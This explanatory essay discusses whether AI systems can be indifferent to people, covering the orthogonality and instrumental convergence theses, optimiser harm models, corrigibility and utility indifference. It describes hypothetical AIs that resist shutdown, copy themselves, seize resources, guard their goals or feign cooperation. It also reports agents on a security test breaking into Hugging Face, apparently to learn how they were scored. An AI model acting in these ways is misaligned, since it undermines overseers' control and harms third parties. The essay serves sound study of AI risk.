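# Whether an artificial intelligence can be purely indifferent, and why people attribute motives to AI systems

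## What an indifferent machine would be

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as indifferent, in the sense that a machine works towards its goal without caring what happens to anyone. This can mean that the machine feels nothing, that human welfare plays no part in its decisions, or that nothing at all matters to it. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists have argued about each of these possibilities, and about why people so readily see kindness, spite or ambition in machines. The questions are related because people base their expectations of a machine partly on the motives they see in it, whether or not those motives exist.

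### Three senses of indifference

Indifference of feeling means having no emotional experience. A chess program is a plain example. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how the simplest game-playing machines of his day chose a move. The programmer gives numerical weights to such quantities as the pieces gained or lost, the command of the pieces and their mobility. In the simplest case the score of a move is a weighted sum:

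score = (w₁ × material) + (w₂ × command) + (w₃ × mobility)

The machine calculates this number for every legal move and plays the move with the highest one. The sum includes no feelings, and the procedure doesn't need any. Yet the machine consistently picks moves that its scoring associates with winning, so it is far from indifferent to the result.

Indifference to people means giving human welfare no weight in one's objective. The chess program is indifferent in this sense, since its sum includes nothing for the opponent's good. A dedicated civil servant shows that one can lack feeling without lacking concern. The sociologist Max Weber (1925), in *Bureaucracy*, held that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more completely it removes love, hatred and other emotional elements from official business. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the public servants of his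 model as professional, rule-bound and impersonal. Such an official who inspects bridges may feel very little about the people who cross them and still protect those people, because the rules give weight to their safety. Under cruel rules, an equally detached official would act cruelly. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, describes an upright man "cold and indifferent to the sufferings of others" who helps them out of duty. Kant thought such help had a higher moral worth than help that comes from a warm temperament. One can accept that such a man could exist without accepting Kant's view of the moral worth of his help.

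Hatred differs from both kinds of coldness. Someone who hates a neighbour feels strongly and gives the neighbour's welfare a good deal of weight, but wants it to be worse. A machine that is indifferent to people would give their welfare no weight, positive or negative.

Indifference between outcomes means valuing them exactly equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats "better" and "equal in value to" as the two fundamental comparative concepts, and writes them A ≻ B and A ∼ B. Logicians usually derive both from one relation, A ≽ B, "at least as good as". A person is indifferent between A and B when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally, for example, might toss a coin to choose between them. The coin is an extreme case because it has no preferences. Strictly speaking, it isn't even indifferent, since the person has compared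 the drinks and ranked them equal, while tossing a coin involves no comparison. But in both cases no preference influences the result, unlike in the chess program.

### Optimisers, preferences and motives

An optimiser is a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on some measure, called its objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, add that the search must run inside the system and that the system must explicitly represent the objective. A bottle cap meets neither condition. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but its designer did the searching, among possible caps. On their definition, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an optimiser, because the answer depends on the algorithm inside it, and any behaviour, even a brick's, can be described as pursuing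 some objective.

A single machine can involve more than one search. Wiener described a game machine that searches for moves and scores them with a set of weights. From time to time, it stops playing to search its record of past games for the weights that correspond best to wins rather than losses or draws. Modern machine learning relies on this second kind of search at enormous scale. A training algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network performs well on some measure. The finished network may or may not run a search of its own.

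A preference is a disposition to choose one outcome over another, with or without any feeling. Economists separated preference from pleasure decades ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had largely agreed that people decide in pursuit of pleasure, so preferring something meant getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should keep to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone and dropping mental states altogether. Most economists did not follow him, and philosophers still dispute whether preference, as economists use the term, is a mental state. A definition that doesn't require feeling is useful for machines because an observer can test for a preference without first settling whether the machine has experiences.

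A motive is a lasting internal state that explains why a system pursues an outcome, and that would still steer it if circumstances changed. A record of the system's choices cannot establish that such a state exists. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" produce identical behaviour. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the program walks past a door to reach a red object there, its training gave it a motive that its designers did not intend and could not have seen in its earlier successes.

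In people, an emotion involves both a feeling and a set of effects. Fear is unpleasant, and it also holds people's attention and makes them more likely to flee. A functional emotion is an internal state that has some of these effects, whether or not the system feels anything.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as motives or feelings, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an observer's interpretation, which may or may not be well grounded. The paper also draws on a distinction from psychology between two groups of capacities that people attribute to other minds. Agency covers planning, self-control and communication, while experience covers pain, pleasure and hunger. People can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it, which is roughly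 how they see the chess program. The opposite mistake is mechanomorphism, the assumption that a machine must behave like a stereotypical machine. (Freire and colleagues instead use the word for seeing machine-like properties in things that are not machines.) Wiener noticed the tendency to anthropomorphize even in his simplest case. He wrote that a human opponent cannot help evaluating the machine's "chess personality", and finds it rigid.

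### From Wiener to Yudkowsky

Wiener worried about the gap between what people ask of a machine and what they want. He rejected the view, common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put in, and that people will therefore always remain in charge. Draughts programs were already a counterexample, since they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. Machines also act so fast that a person may not understand what one is doing until it is too late to stop it.

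Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. The owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A worse case was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

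None of these cases depends on what the machine feels. The factory program always ranks more bottles above fewer, so it is not indifferent between outcomes. The trouble arises because its objective has no term for sales or for the owner.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) asked why anyone would expect a machine to have human motives, a question Wiener had not raised. Yudkowsky was writing for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main example was a punch on the nose. A person who is punched feels their blood race and their fists close before they think anything. A newly built AI would have only an unexpected bad event to think about, and the obvious lesson would be to avoid standing in the same place again.

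Before hitting back, the AI would have to reason through several steps that people never notice. It would need to realise that the blow was deliberate and that the attacker meant to damage the AI itself, rather than its memory chips or the traffic system it runs. It would need the idea of an opponent, perhaps borrowed from games such as chess. Finally, it would have to see that hitting back might change how others behave in future. People skip these steps because evolution has given them a reflex. Yudkowsky claims more generally that instincts of this sort are complex adaptations with many working parts, which do not appear in source code by themselves.

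He applied the same reasoning to selfishness and pain. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on the individual, and a designed mind has no such history. An AI that gets distracted, trips over a banana peel and breaks a toe can lower the priority of whatever distracted it and avoid putting stress on the toe. These responses serve much of the purpose of pain, and on his account they do not require pain itself.

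By this argument, intelligence alone does not make a machine either kind or spiteful. In a footnote, Yudkowsky described a traffic-control AI that starts running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. The AI is an ordinary traffic controller, not a fanatic, and has no notion that running people over is bad. In a much-repeated sentence, Yudkowsky (2008) later wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else.

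This is a persuasive answer to the belief that any intelligent being must want revenge or put itself first. It is less informative about any particular machine, because so much depends on how people build it. Yudkowsky had in mind a system whose programmers design its goals, and he described the young AI as a blank slate. As an exception, he allowed in another footnote that a fairly stupid AI might pick up "punch back" from its memories of human literature, or might just as easily burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it.

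### How language models changed the question

The systems most people now call AI are much closer to that footnote than to the blank slate. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and developers make it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, the network is given an immense amount of text, much of it written by people, and is trained to predict how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to make the next one slightly better. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but is not yet an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want and reward answers that people rate highly, so that it responds helpfully to requests. Further reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led to a reward,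 rewards the model for success at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer code. When connected to tools such as a web browser and a memory, the model can work as an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps to achieve a result.

The first stage matters most for Yudkowsky's argument. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a good predictor of human text has to model the people in it. They had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent what David wanted and what Linda did not know. On their account, pre-training leaves the network able to simulate a huge number of such characters, and later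 training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore think we can discuss the Assistant's goals as we would David's, though it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network itself.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. A version of Anthropic's model Claude, put in charge of a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers would have little reason to reward such a claim, but a predictor of human text could easily produce it. The episode is good evidence that human traits carry over from the text, but it isn't evidence of feeling, and it doesn't show how much weight the system gives to the customer's interests. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether the network has some agency of its own apart from the character.

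The premise of *2001* no longer holds in its simple form. Something like human motives can appear in a language model without anyone designing them in, because the training text is full of them, both generous and vindictive. Reinforcement learning then adds a pressure towards success at tasks, which resembles Wiener's factory more than a character in a novel. How much of each survives in a finished system has to be determined by experiment and can't be inferred from the fact that the system is a machine.

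The answer also depends on which indifference is in dispute. The argument that an optimiser can harm people without ill will concerns indifference to people, and it doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. Whether a system can act while preferring nothing is a question about indifference between outcomes, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's view that computers cannot care bears on it. The debate over whether machines need emotions to make good decisions concerns indifference of feeling. Research on the motives that language models acquire in training bears mainly on indifference to people, and can investigate functional emotions more easily than felt ones. The psychology of how people read motives into moving shapes and talking machines involves all three senses, since an observer can infer a feeling from a warm tone, and real concern from the feeling. Users deciding whether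 to trust a system, and regulators deciding what to require of its maker, most need to know whether the system gives human welfare any weight when it acts.

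## How an optimiser can harm people without ill will

The traffic controller can run over pedestrians without malice if its objective leaves them out. Yudkowsky's much-repeated sentence about hate, love and atoms comes near the end of a scenario in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In this scenario, an AI far more intelligent than people has obtained molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. The AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its objective, and would not bother with robot armies or blackmail. This would kill everyone unless the objective specifically accounted for what happens to living things.

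The conclusion requires a system that lacks concern for people, is powerful enough to take what it can use, and can use things that people need. A chess program on a laptop also lacks concern for people, but it harms nobody because it doesn't have that power.

### Final goals and useful means

Yudkowsky thought that people misjudge artificial minds because every powerful intelligence their ancestors met was another human being. He asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humanity in a tiny circle in one corner. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this picture into a precise claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the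 other is final goals, an agent could sit at nearly any point. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

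Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is fairly modest on this definition, because skill at finding means does not determine which ends to pursue.

His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many ends. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had already argued that almost all advanced systems would try to protect themselves, guard their objectives against modification and acquire resources. His shortest version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. In a talk posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*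 (2009), he predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

Bostrom preferred not to call these tendencies drives, because the word suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though people with all sorts of goals do better if they file one. His own list has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, has a reason to keep that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if its future self wants something else.

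These reasons do not apply to every agent. Staying in existence helps only an agent whose goal extends into the future. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces equally powerful rivals. Where the reasons do apply, they can bring an agent into conflict with people even if it has no interest in them, because people use resources, are made of resources, and might try to switch the agent off.

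### Ten units of land

A small example shows how the harm depends on the weight that an objective gives to people. Suppose an optimiser divides ten units of land between a factory, which gets x units, and a garden that feeds the local people, which gets y. It maximises

(1 − w) ln x + w ln y, where x + y = 10

Here w is the weight on the garden. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of land adds less to the score than the one before. Extra land raises the score at a rate of (1 − w)/x in the factory and w/y in the garden. At the best split these rates are equal, since otherwise moving some land from one use to the other would raise the score. Setting them equal gives y = 10w.

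When the weight given to people, w, is 0.5, the garden gets 5 units. At w = 0.01 it gets 0.1 units, and at w = 0 it gets nothing. The optimiser uses the same method each time, and only w changes. If the people need at least one unit to survive, they starve at w = 0.01 as well as at w = 0. An objective can therefore include people and still give them too little weight to keep them alive.

Now suppose that the factory can use only 6 units and that any further land adds nothing to its score.

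| Weight on the garden (w) | Garden's land if the factory can use all 10 units | Garden's land if the factory can use only 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 4 |
| negative | as close to 0 as possible | as close to 0 as possible |

An indifferent optimiser, with w = 0, has no reason either to take the other 4 units or to leave them. Every split that gives the factory at least 6 units scores the same, so how much land the garden gets may depend on a trivial detail such as the order in which the program checks its options. A hostile optimiser has a negative w and counts the garden's loss as a gain, so it takes the spare land even though the factory can't use it. A very small positive weight, which did almost nothing for the garden when land was scarce, now secures all 4 spare units for it.

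Real limits of this kind may be harder to find than the example suggests. Bostrom imagined an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would add less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources and checking used up nothing it cared about. In the same way, an optimiser might put guard posts or a backup generator on the 4 spare units of land. The limit protects the garden only if the optimiser has no use at all for that land, or if even the slight weight it gives the garden outweighs that use.

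### When leaving something out must do harm

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. The land optimiser at w = 0 is an example. It controls two variables but its objective depends on only one, so it sets the garden's land to zero, the lowest possible value.

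The word "often" in Russell's remark is important. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the remark is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when the optimiser pushes something to a level that would never occur naturally, but this is less clear when the optimiser needs only ordinary values, as with the factory that needs 6 units and no more.

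Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when the harm must occur. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and would always like more of each. A robot has an objective that covers only some of them. The model makes three further assumptions:

- More of any attribute in the robot's objective always raises its score.
- Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so having more of one eventually means having less of another.
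- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above that level, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

The lowest level may still be tolerable, so a second theorem deals with how bad things get. It assumes that, for any standard of how well off the person should be, the physically possible states of the world that meet it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually leaves the person below the standard, however low it is. This happens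 whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits at least one, and whatever search method the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If it starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rises at first, then falls, so early results would look encouraging.

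The theorem does not apply to the factory that can use only 6 units, because more land does not always raise its score. It also would not apply to people living on land where nobody could build a factory, because taking that land would not raise the score. The theorem therefore covers cases where people and the optimiser compete for the same resource, and doesn't show that every omission from the objective is dangerous.

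Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also distinguish waste from indifference. If the robot might wreck a missing attribute for a trivial gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. An "efficient" robot, which is close to the indifferent optimiser, lowers a missing attribute only when doing so helps its objective. People can benefit from such a robot if its objective covers the attributes that matter most to them at the time, and if they revise the objective as circumstances change. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for them to react, and it must not interfere with their revisions. Omohundro's chess robot would interfere, because it has a reason to protect its objective.

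### Predictions that treat AI as a person or as a lawnmower

These arguments do not depend on what an AI feels. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reject arguments that rely on assumptions about an AI's feelings, even when they like the conclusions. For example, the argument that future AIs will resent working hard without pay and take revenge on humanity would help their case, but they call it anthropomorphic. As in Yudkowsky's example of the punch on the nose, an AI can be intelligent without being vengeful.

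They also reject the prediction that an AI will carry on with a task until humanity dies as a side effect, never knowing that anyone wanted something different. This prediction is mechanomorphic, because it assumes that an AI must be as oblivious as a runaway lawnmower. An AI that predicted the world well enough to be so dangerous would know exactly what its operators meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it would not care. The land optimiser could likewise know everything about the garden, including the name of every person it feeds, and still divide the land according to w. This failure differs from the one in "The Monkey's Paw", since a machine could understand a wish perfectly and have no reason to grant it.

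The two errors can occur together. In the film *The Matrix*, the machines are cold and logical, and human emotion disgusts them, although disgust is an emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares trace both errors to the belief that a mind has to work like a human mind if it works at all. People who hold this belief will conclude either that a capable machine must be like a person or that a machine unlike a person can't be capable. The chess champion Garry Kasparov drew the second conclusion in 1989, eight years before he lost a match to the computer Deep Blue.

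Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that advanced AI is much more likely to be indifferent to humanity than to hate it. This prediction needs evidence about what training produces, because avoiding the two errors only removes some bad reasons for expecting hatred or obliviousness. Someone who expects an AI to be indifferent merely because it is a machine repeats the mechanomorphic mistake.

### Whether an intelligent agent would see reasons to care

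Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent being to realise that it ought to care about others. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants. They can object that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to discover these facts, and would then change its goal.

Bostrom replied that his thesis concerns skill at reaching goals, which need not include sensitivity to moral reasons. He borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom didn't need to decide whether it was, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could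 plan very well but lack the ability to understand them fully.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument that AI might wipe out humanity uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, but the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody else has set.

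Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Game programs already surpass people, but they are harmless because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, the program would have to take a wider view and realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this could not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that the machine could have the first thought but not the second.

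The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent program could consider either thought. But it need not accept a claim it considers, just as greater intelligence does not make anyone more likely to decide that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose an AI that maximises paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, and switching would usually result in fewer.

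Häggström found exceptions to the rule that an AI would resist changes to its goal. An AI built to maximise paperclips would agree to change its goal if a more powerful AI promised a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the first AI refused, because agreeing would result in more paperclips.

Häggström thinks moral facts would prevent the danger only if they exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. All three claims are disputed. He is sceptical, but he admits that his own argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a final goal can stay fixed under reflection, which the three claims together would rule out. Even if all three are true, humans might not survive. Häggström cites a possibility Bostrom discussed, in which the true morality counts only pleasure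 and a moral AI converts all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Müller and Cannon are right that broad intelligence brings an ability to think about goals, but it is less clear that it brings any pressure towards concern for people. When people revise their goals, they can usually draw on other concerns, such as sympathy, a wish for approval or a dislike of hypocrisy. An optimiser whose objective contains only the factory has no such concerns. Their objection applies better to systems with many loosely connected goals, because reflection could strengthen some goals at the expense of others. Language models may well be such systems. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong and that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage.

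### From possible to likely

Even if Bostrom's reply succeeds, it shows only that a highly intelligent and indifferent AI is possible. He wrote in a footnote that nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely developers are to build a particular kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people discussing AI risk defend this modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

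Arguing that indifference is likely requires a premise about how people make AI systems. Bostrom's premise was that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was reasonable for a machine whose programmers write out its goal, since pi is much easier to define than welfare. It applies less well to language models, which absorb so much from human writing that a developer would have to remove a great deal to make one value only pi. But a system can fall well short of pure indifference and still be dangerous, as in the example of the garden with a weight of 0.01.

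Good behaviour is limited evidence of concern. Bostrom pointed out that an agent whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn on them once it expected more digits without them. An optimiser with w = 0 would feed the gardeners if its factory needed their labour. An observer could tell whether it gave their welfare any weight only by knowing what it would do with the garden once the factory could run without them.

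## Whether a system can act while preferring nothing

The land optimiser gave the garden no weight, but it still ranked some outcomes above others, since more factory land meant a higher score. A system indifferent between all outcomes would have no such ranking. It could still act, just as a tossed coin lands on one side, but its objective would not explain why it did one thing rather than another.

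### When every outcome has the same value

Suppose that a delivery robot at a junction can turn left, turn right or stay where it is. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the standard rule for such choices, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. To find the expected value of an action a, the agent multiplies the value U of each possible outcome o by the probability p of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

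E[U | a] = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of delivering a parcel if it turns left and a 10% chance if it turns right. If it values a delivery at 1 and a failure at 0, turning left has an expected value of 0.9 and turning right has an expected value of 0.1, so it turns left. If it instead values every outcome at 5, turning left has an expected value of (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) = 5. Every other action, including driving into a canal, also has an expected value of 5, because the probabilities of its outcomes add up to 1. Every action is therefore optimal, and neither more intelligence nor better knowledge of the roads would help the robot choose.

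A program that prefers nothing still has to do something, so it might pick an action at random or take the first one on its list. If a delivery robot's list begins with "left", the robot will turn left at every junction, and an onlooker might think it was going somewhere. If roadworks close the street, a robot that values deliveries looks for another route, while the indifferent robot takes whichever action is now first on its list. The indifferent robot also has no reason to stay switched on or gather resources, so the instrumental convergence thesis does not apply to it. It could run somebody over, but it would not work around attempts to stop it.

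A designer cannot bring a system gradually closer to preferring nothing by making its values smaller. As Soares and colleagues note, multiplying all of an agent's values by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged, as does adding the same number to all of them. A robot that values a delivery at 0.001 and a failure at 0 therefore takes the same route as one that values them at 1 and 0.

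The same problem arises with agents designed around a reward. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a designer can always make an agent indifferent by deleting every part of its planning model that assigns value. But this also removes any connection between the reward and what the agent does.

David Hume made a related claim about people in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), arguing that reason alone can never move anyone to act. A thirsty man can work out by reason that the well is to his left, but he won't go there unless he wants water. Kant thought that reason could move his cold, upright man to help others. The calculation for the robot shows only that an optimiser needs a ranking. It does not settle this dispute, because Kant's man also ranks helping above not helping, and Hume and Kant disagree about where such a ranking comes from.

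Strictly speaking, a purely indifferent optimiser is a program whose search has no effect on what it does. A system that searches among options and reliably brings about one kind of result has a preference, in the sense of a disposition to choose, even if it feels nothing.

Having preferences doesn't show that a system has feelings. A chess program has preferences and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. Even Hume allowed for calm passions, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel. An objective that scores every outcome the same wouldn't prove that a system felt nothing, either, since a being might have experiences without preferring one outcome to another.

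### The case that AI has no wants of its own

Some writers accept that AI systems produce results but deny that they want anything, and find this reassuring. Boden's 2018 essay *Robot says* begins with John Marcher, a Henry James character who believes that something sets him apart from everyone else. The difference turns out to be that no one has ever really mattered to him. Boden remarks that this distinguishes him from other people, but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

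According to the abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, the lecture on which Boden based her essay, people care about things because they have needs, which they largely share. They accept their more individual goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals. In an interview published as *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), Boden gave two reasons for thinking that robots would not take over: they would not be intelligent enough, and they would not want to. The first reason looks less certain now than it did then.

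Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, reached a similar conclusion by considering what computers are. In *Computers Don't Want* (Fortnow, 2025), a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he thinks of computing as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads its input, follows instructions and writes its output. Such machines can behave in ways that nobody can work out from their code, but he warns against treating that complexity as evidence of desires. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he attributes this to its training, not to independent agency.

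The engineer Eric Drexler, like Yudkowsky, thinks that people expect machines to have desires because evolution, which selects for survival, shaped every intelligence they have met. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) says that AI developers instead select network settings, designs and training methods for performance on tasks, not for the survival of any particular system. He compares this to breeding cattle for docility, and thinks it produces "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

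Drexler adds that it is often unclear what would be trying to survive. A single product may call on dozens of models, each for a few moments. Many copies of a system may share what each one learns, so the knowledge lasts even if no individual copy does. The instrumental convergence thesis assumes an agent that acts on a final goal, but Drexler complains that many discussions apply it to any sufficiently intelligent system.

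In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes much of the confusion to two senses of the word "goal". One refers to the drives of evolved creatures, which are non-negotiable, persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself. The other refers to a narrow target that a programmer gives a digital system for a particular context. Boudry thinks that people imagine the first kind of goal when they hear about the second. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings fool birds doesn't know it is deceiving them, but its genes spread because the deception works. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake in deceiving anyone.

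These writers all see dangers in AI. Fortnow worries about malicious users and misplaced trust. Drexler fears systems that become so good at pleasing people that they weaken human judgment. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves, because he accepts that millions of rounds of natural selection could produce real drives. But they claim that AI does not want things for itself by default, and that this removes one common reason for expecting it to rebel.

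### Steering without wanting

Even if much of this case is true, a capable system may still be unsafe. Boden wrote that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", in a passage quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). But a system that reliably steers towards an outcome can put people at risk even if its goal came from a programmer and it has no needs of its own, like Wiener's bottle factory. Boden partly conceded this in the interview. After saying that robots would only do what people designed them to do, she added that they might find solutions "which don't suit us".

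According to *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), Boden thought that Omohundro's argument for basic AI drives begged the question. Her objection is reasonable if "drive" means a felt need. But the argument requires only a system that chooses actions by their effect on some goal, which is why Bostrom avoided the word "drive". People can give the system that goal, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton points out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026).

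Readers who commented on Fortnow's post raised a different weakness in his argument. If brains also carry out computations, then following simple instructions at the lowest level is compatible with having desires at a higher one. A description of each instruction in a chess program would be accurate, but it would not help an opponent work out what the program was trying to do. Fortnow is right that complexity alone is not evidence of desires. The evidence that matters is whether the system keeps reaching the same result when someone puts obstacles in its way.

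Drexler's argument is harder to answer because it is about how systems behave. If a system only responds to requests and stops when it has finished, an assigned goal gives it little reason to protect itself. But in an endnote he lists the exceptions, which he calls contingent agency. Goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour can come from reinforcement learning, from imitating people in the training text, from designs that keep a goal over time, and from economic pressure.

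Much of current practice fits that list. Companies use reinforcement learning to train agents that work through long tasks, because customers will pay for agents that don't give up at the first obstacle. Drexler replies that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. This is a fair point about what happens between games, but during a game the system still has a reason to remove whatever stands between it and winning, and a long enough task gives it plenty of time to do so.

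Readers of Boudry's essay cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the testers scored them. If so, the incident gives some support to both sides. The agents were not fighting for survival like animals, and their interest in the score came from the task. But they attacked a real company, and their having no drives of their own would not have made the attack less harmful.

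Drexler thinks contingent risks are easier to deal with, because people can change the training and design that produce them. He would have separate systems draw up plans, compare them, carry out limited tasks and check the results, while people make the important choices. This avoids building a single agent that pursues its own objectives, though he admits it leaves some risks unaddressed. Other researchers assume developers will build powerful agents with goals anyway, and try to remove just one preference from them.

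### Making shutdown worth the same

Researchers trying to make AI indifferent most want to remove its preference for staying switched on. In *Utility indifference* (2010), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI with explosives attached and a guard ready to detonate them if it turned against people. The precaution fails if the AI can seize the detonator or manipulate the guard. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would gain nothing by interfering with either, and a plan that left the explosives alone would be simpler.

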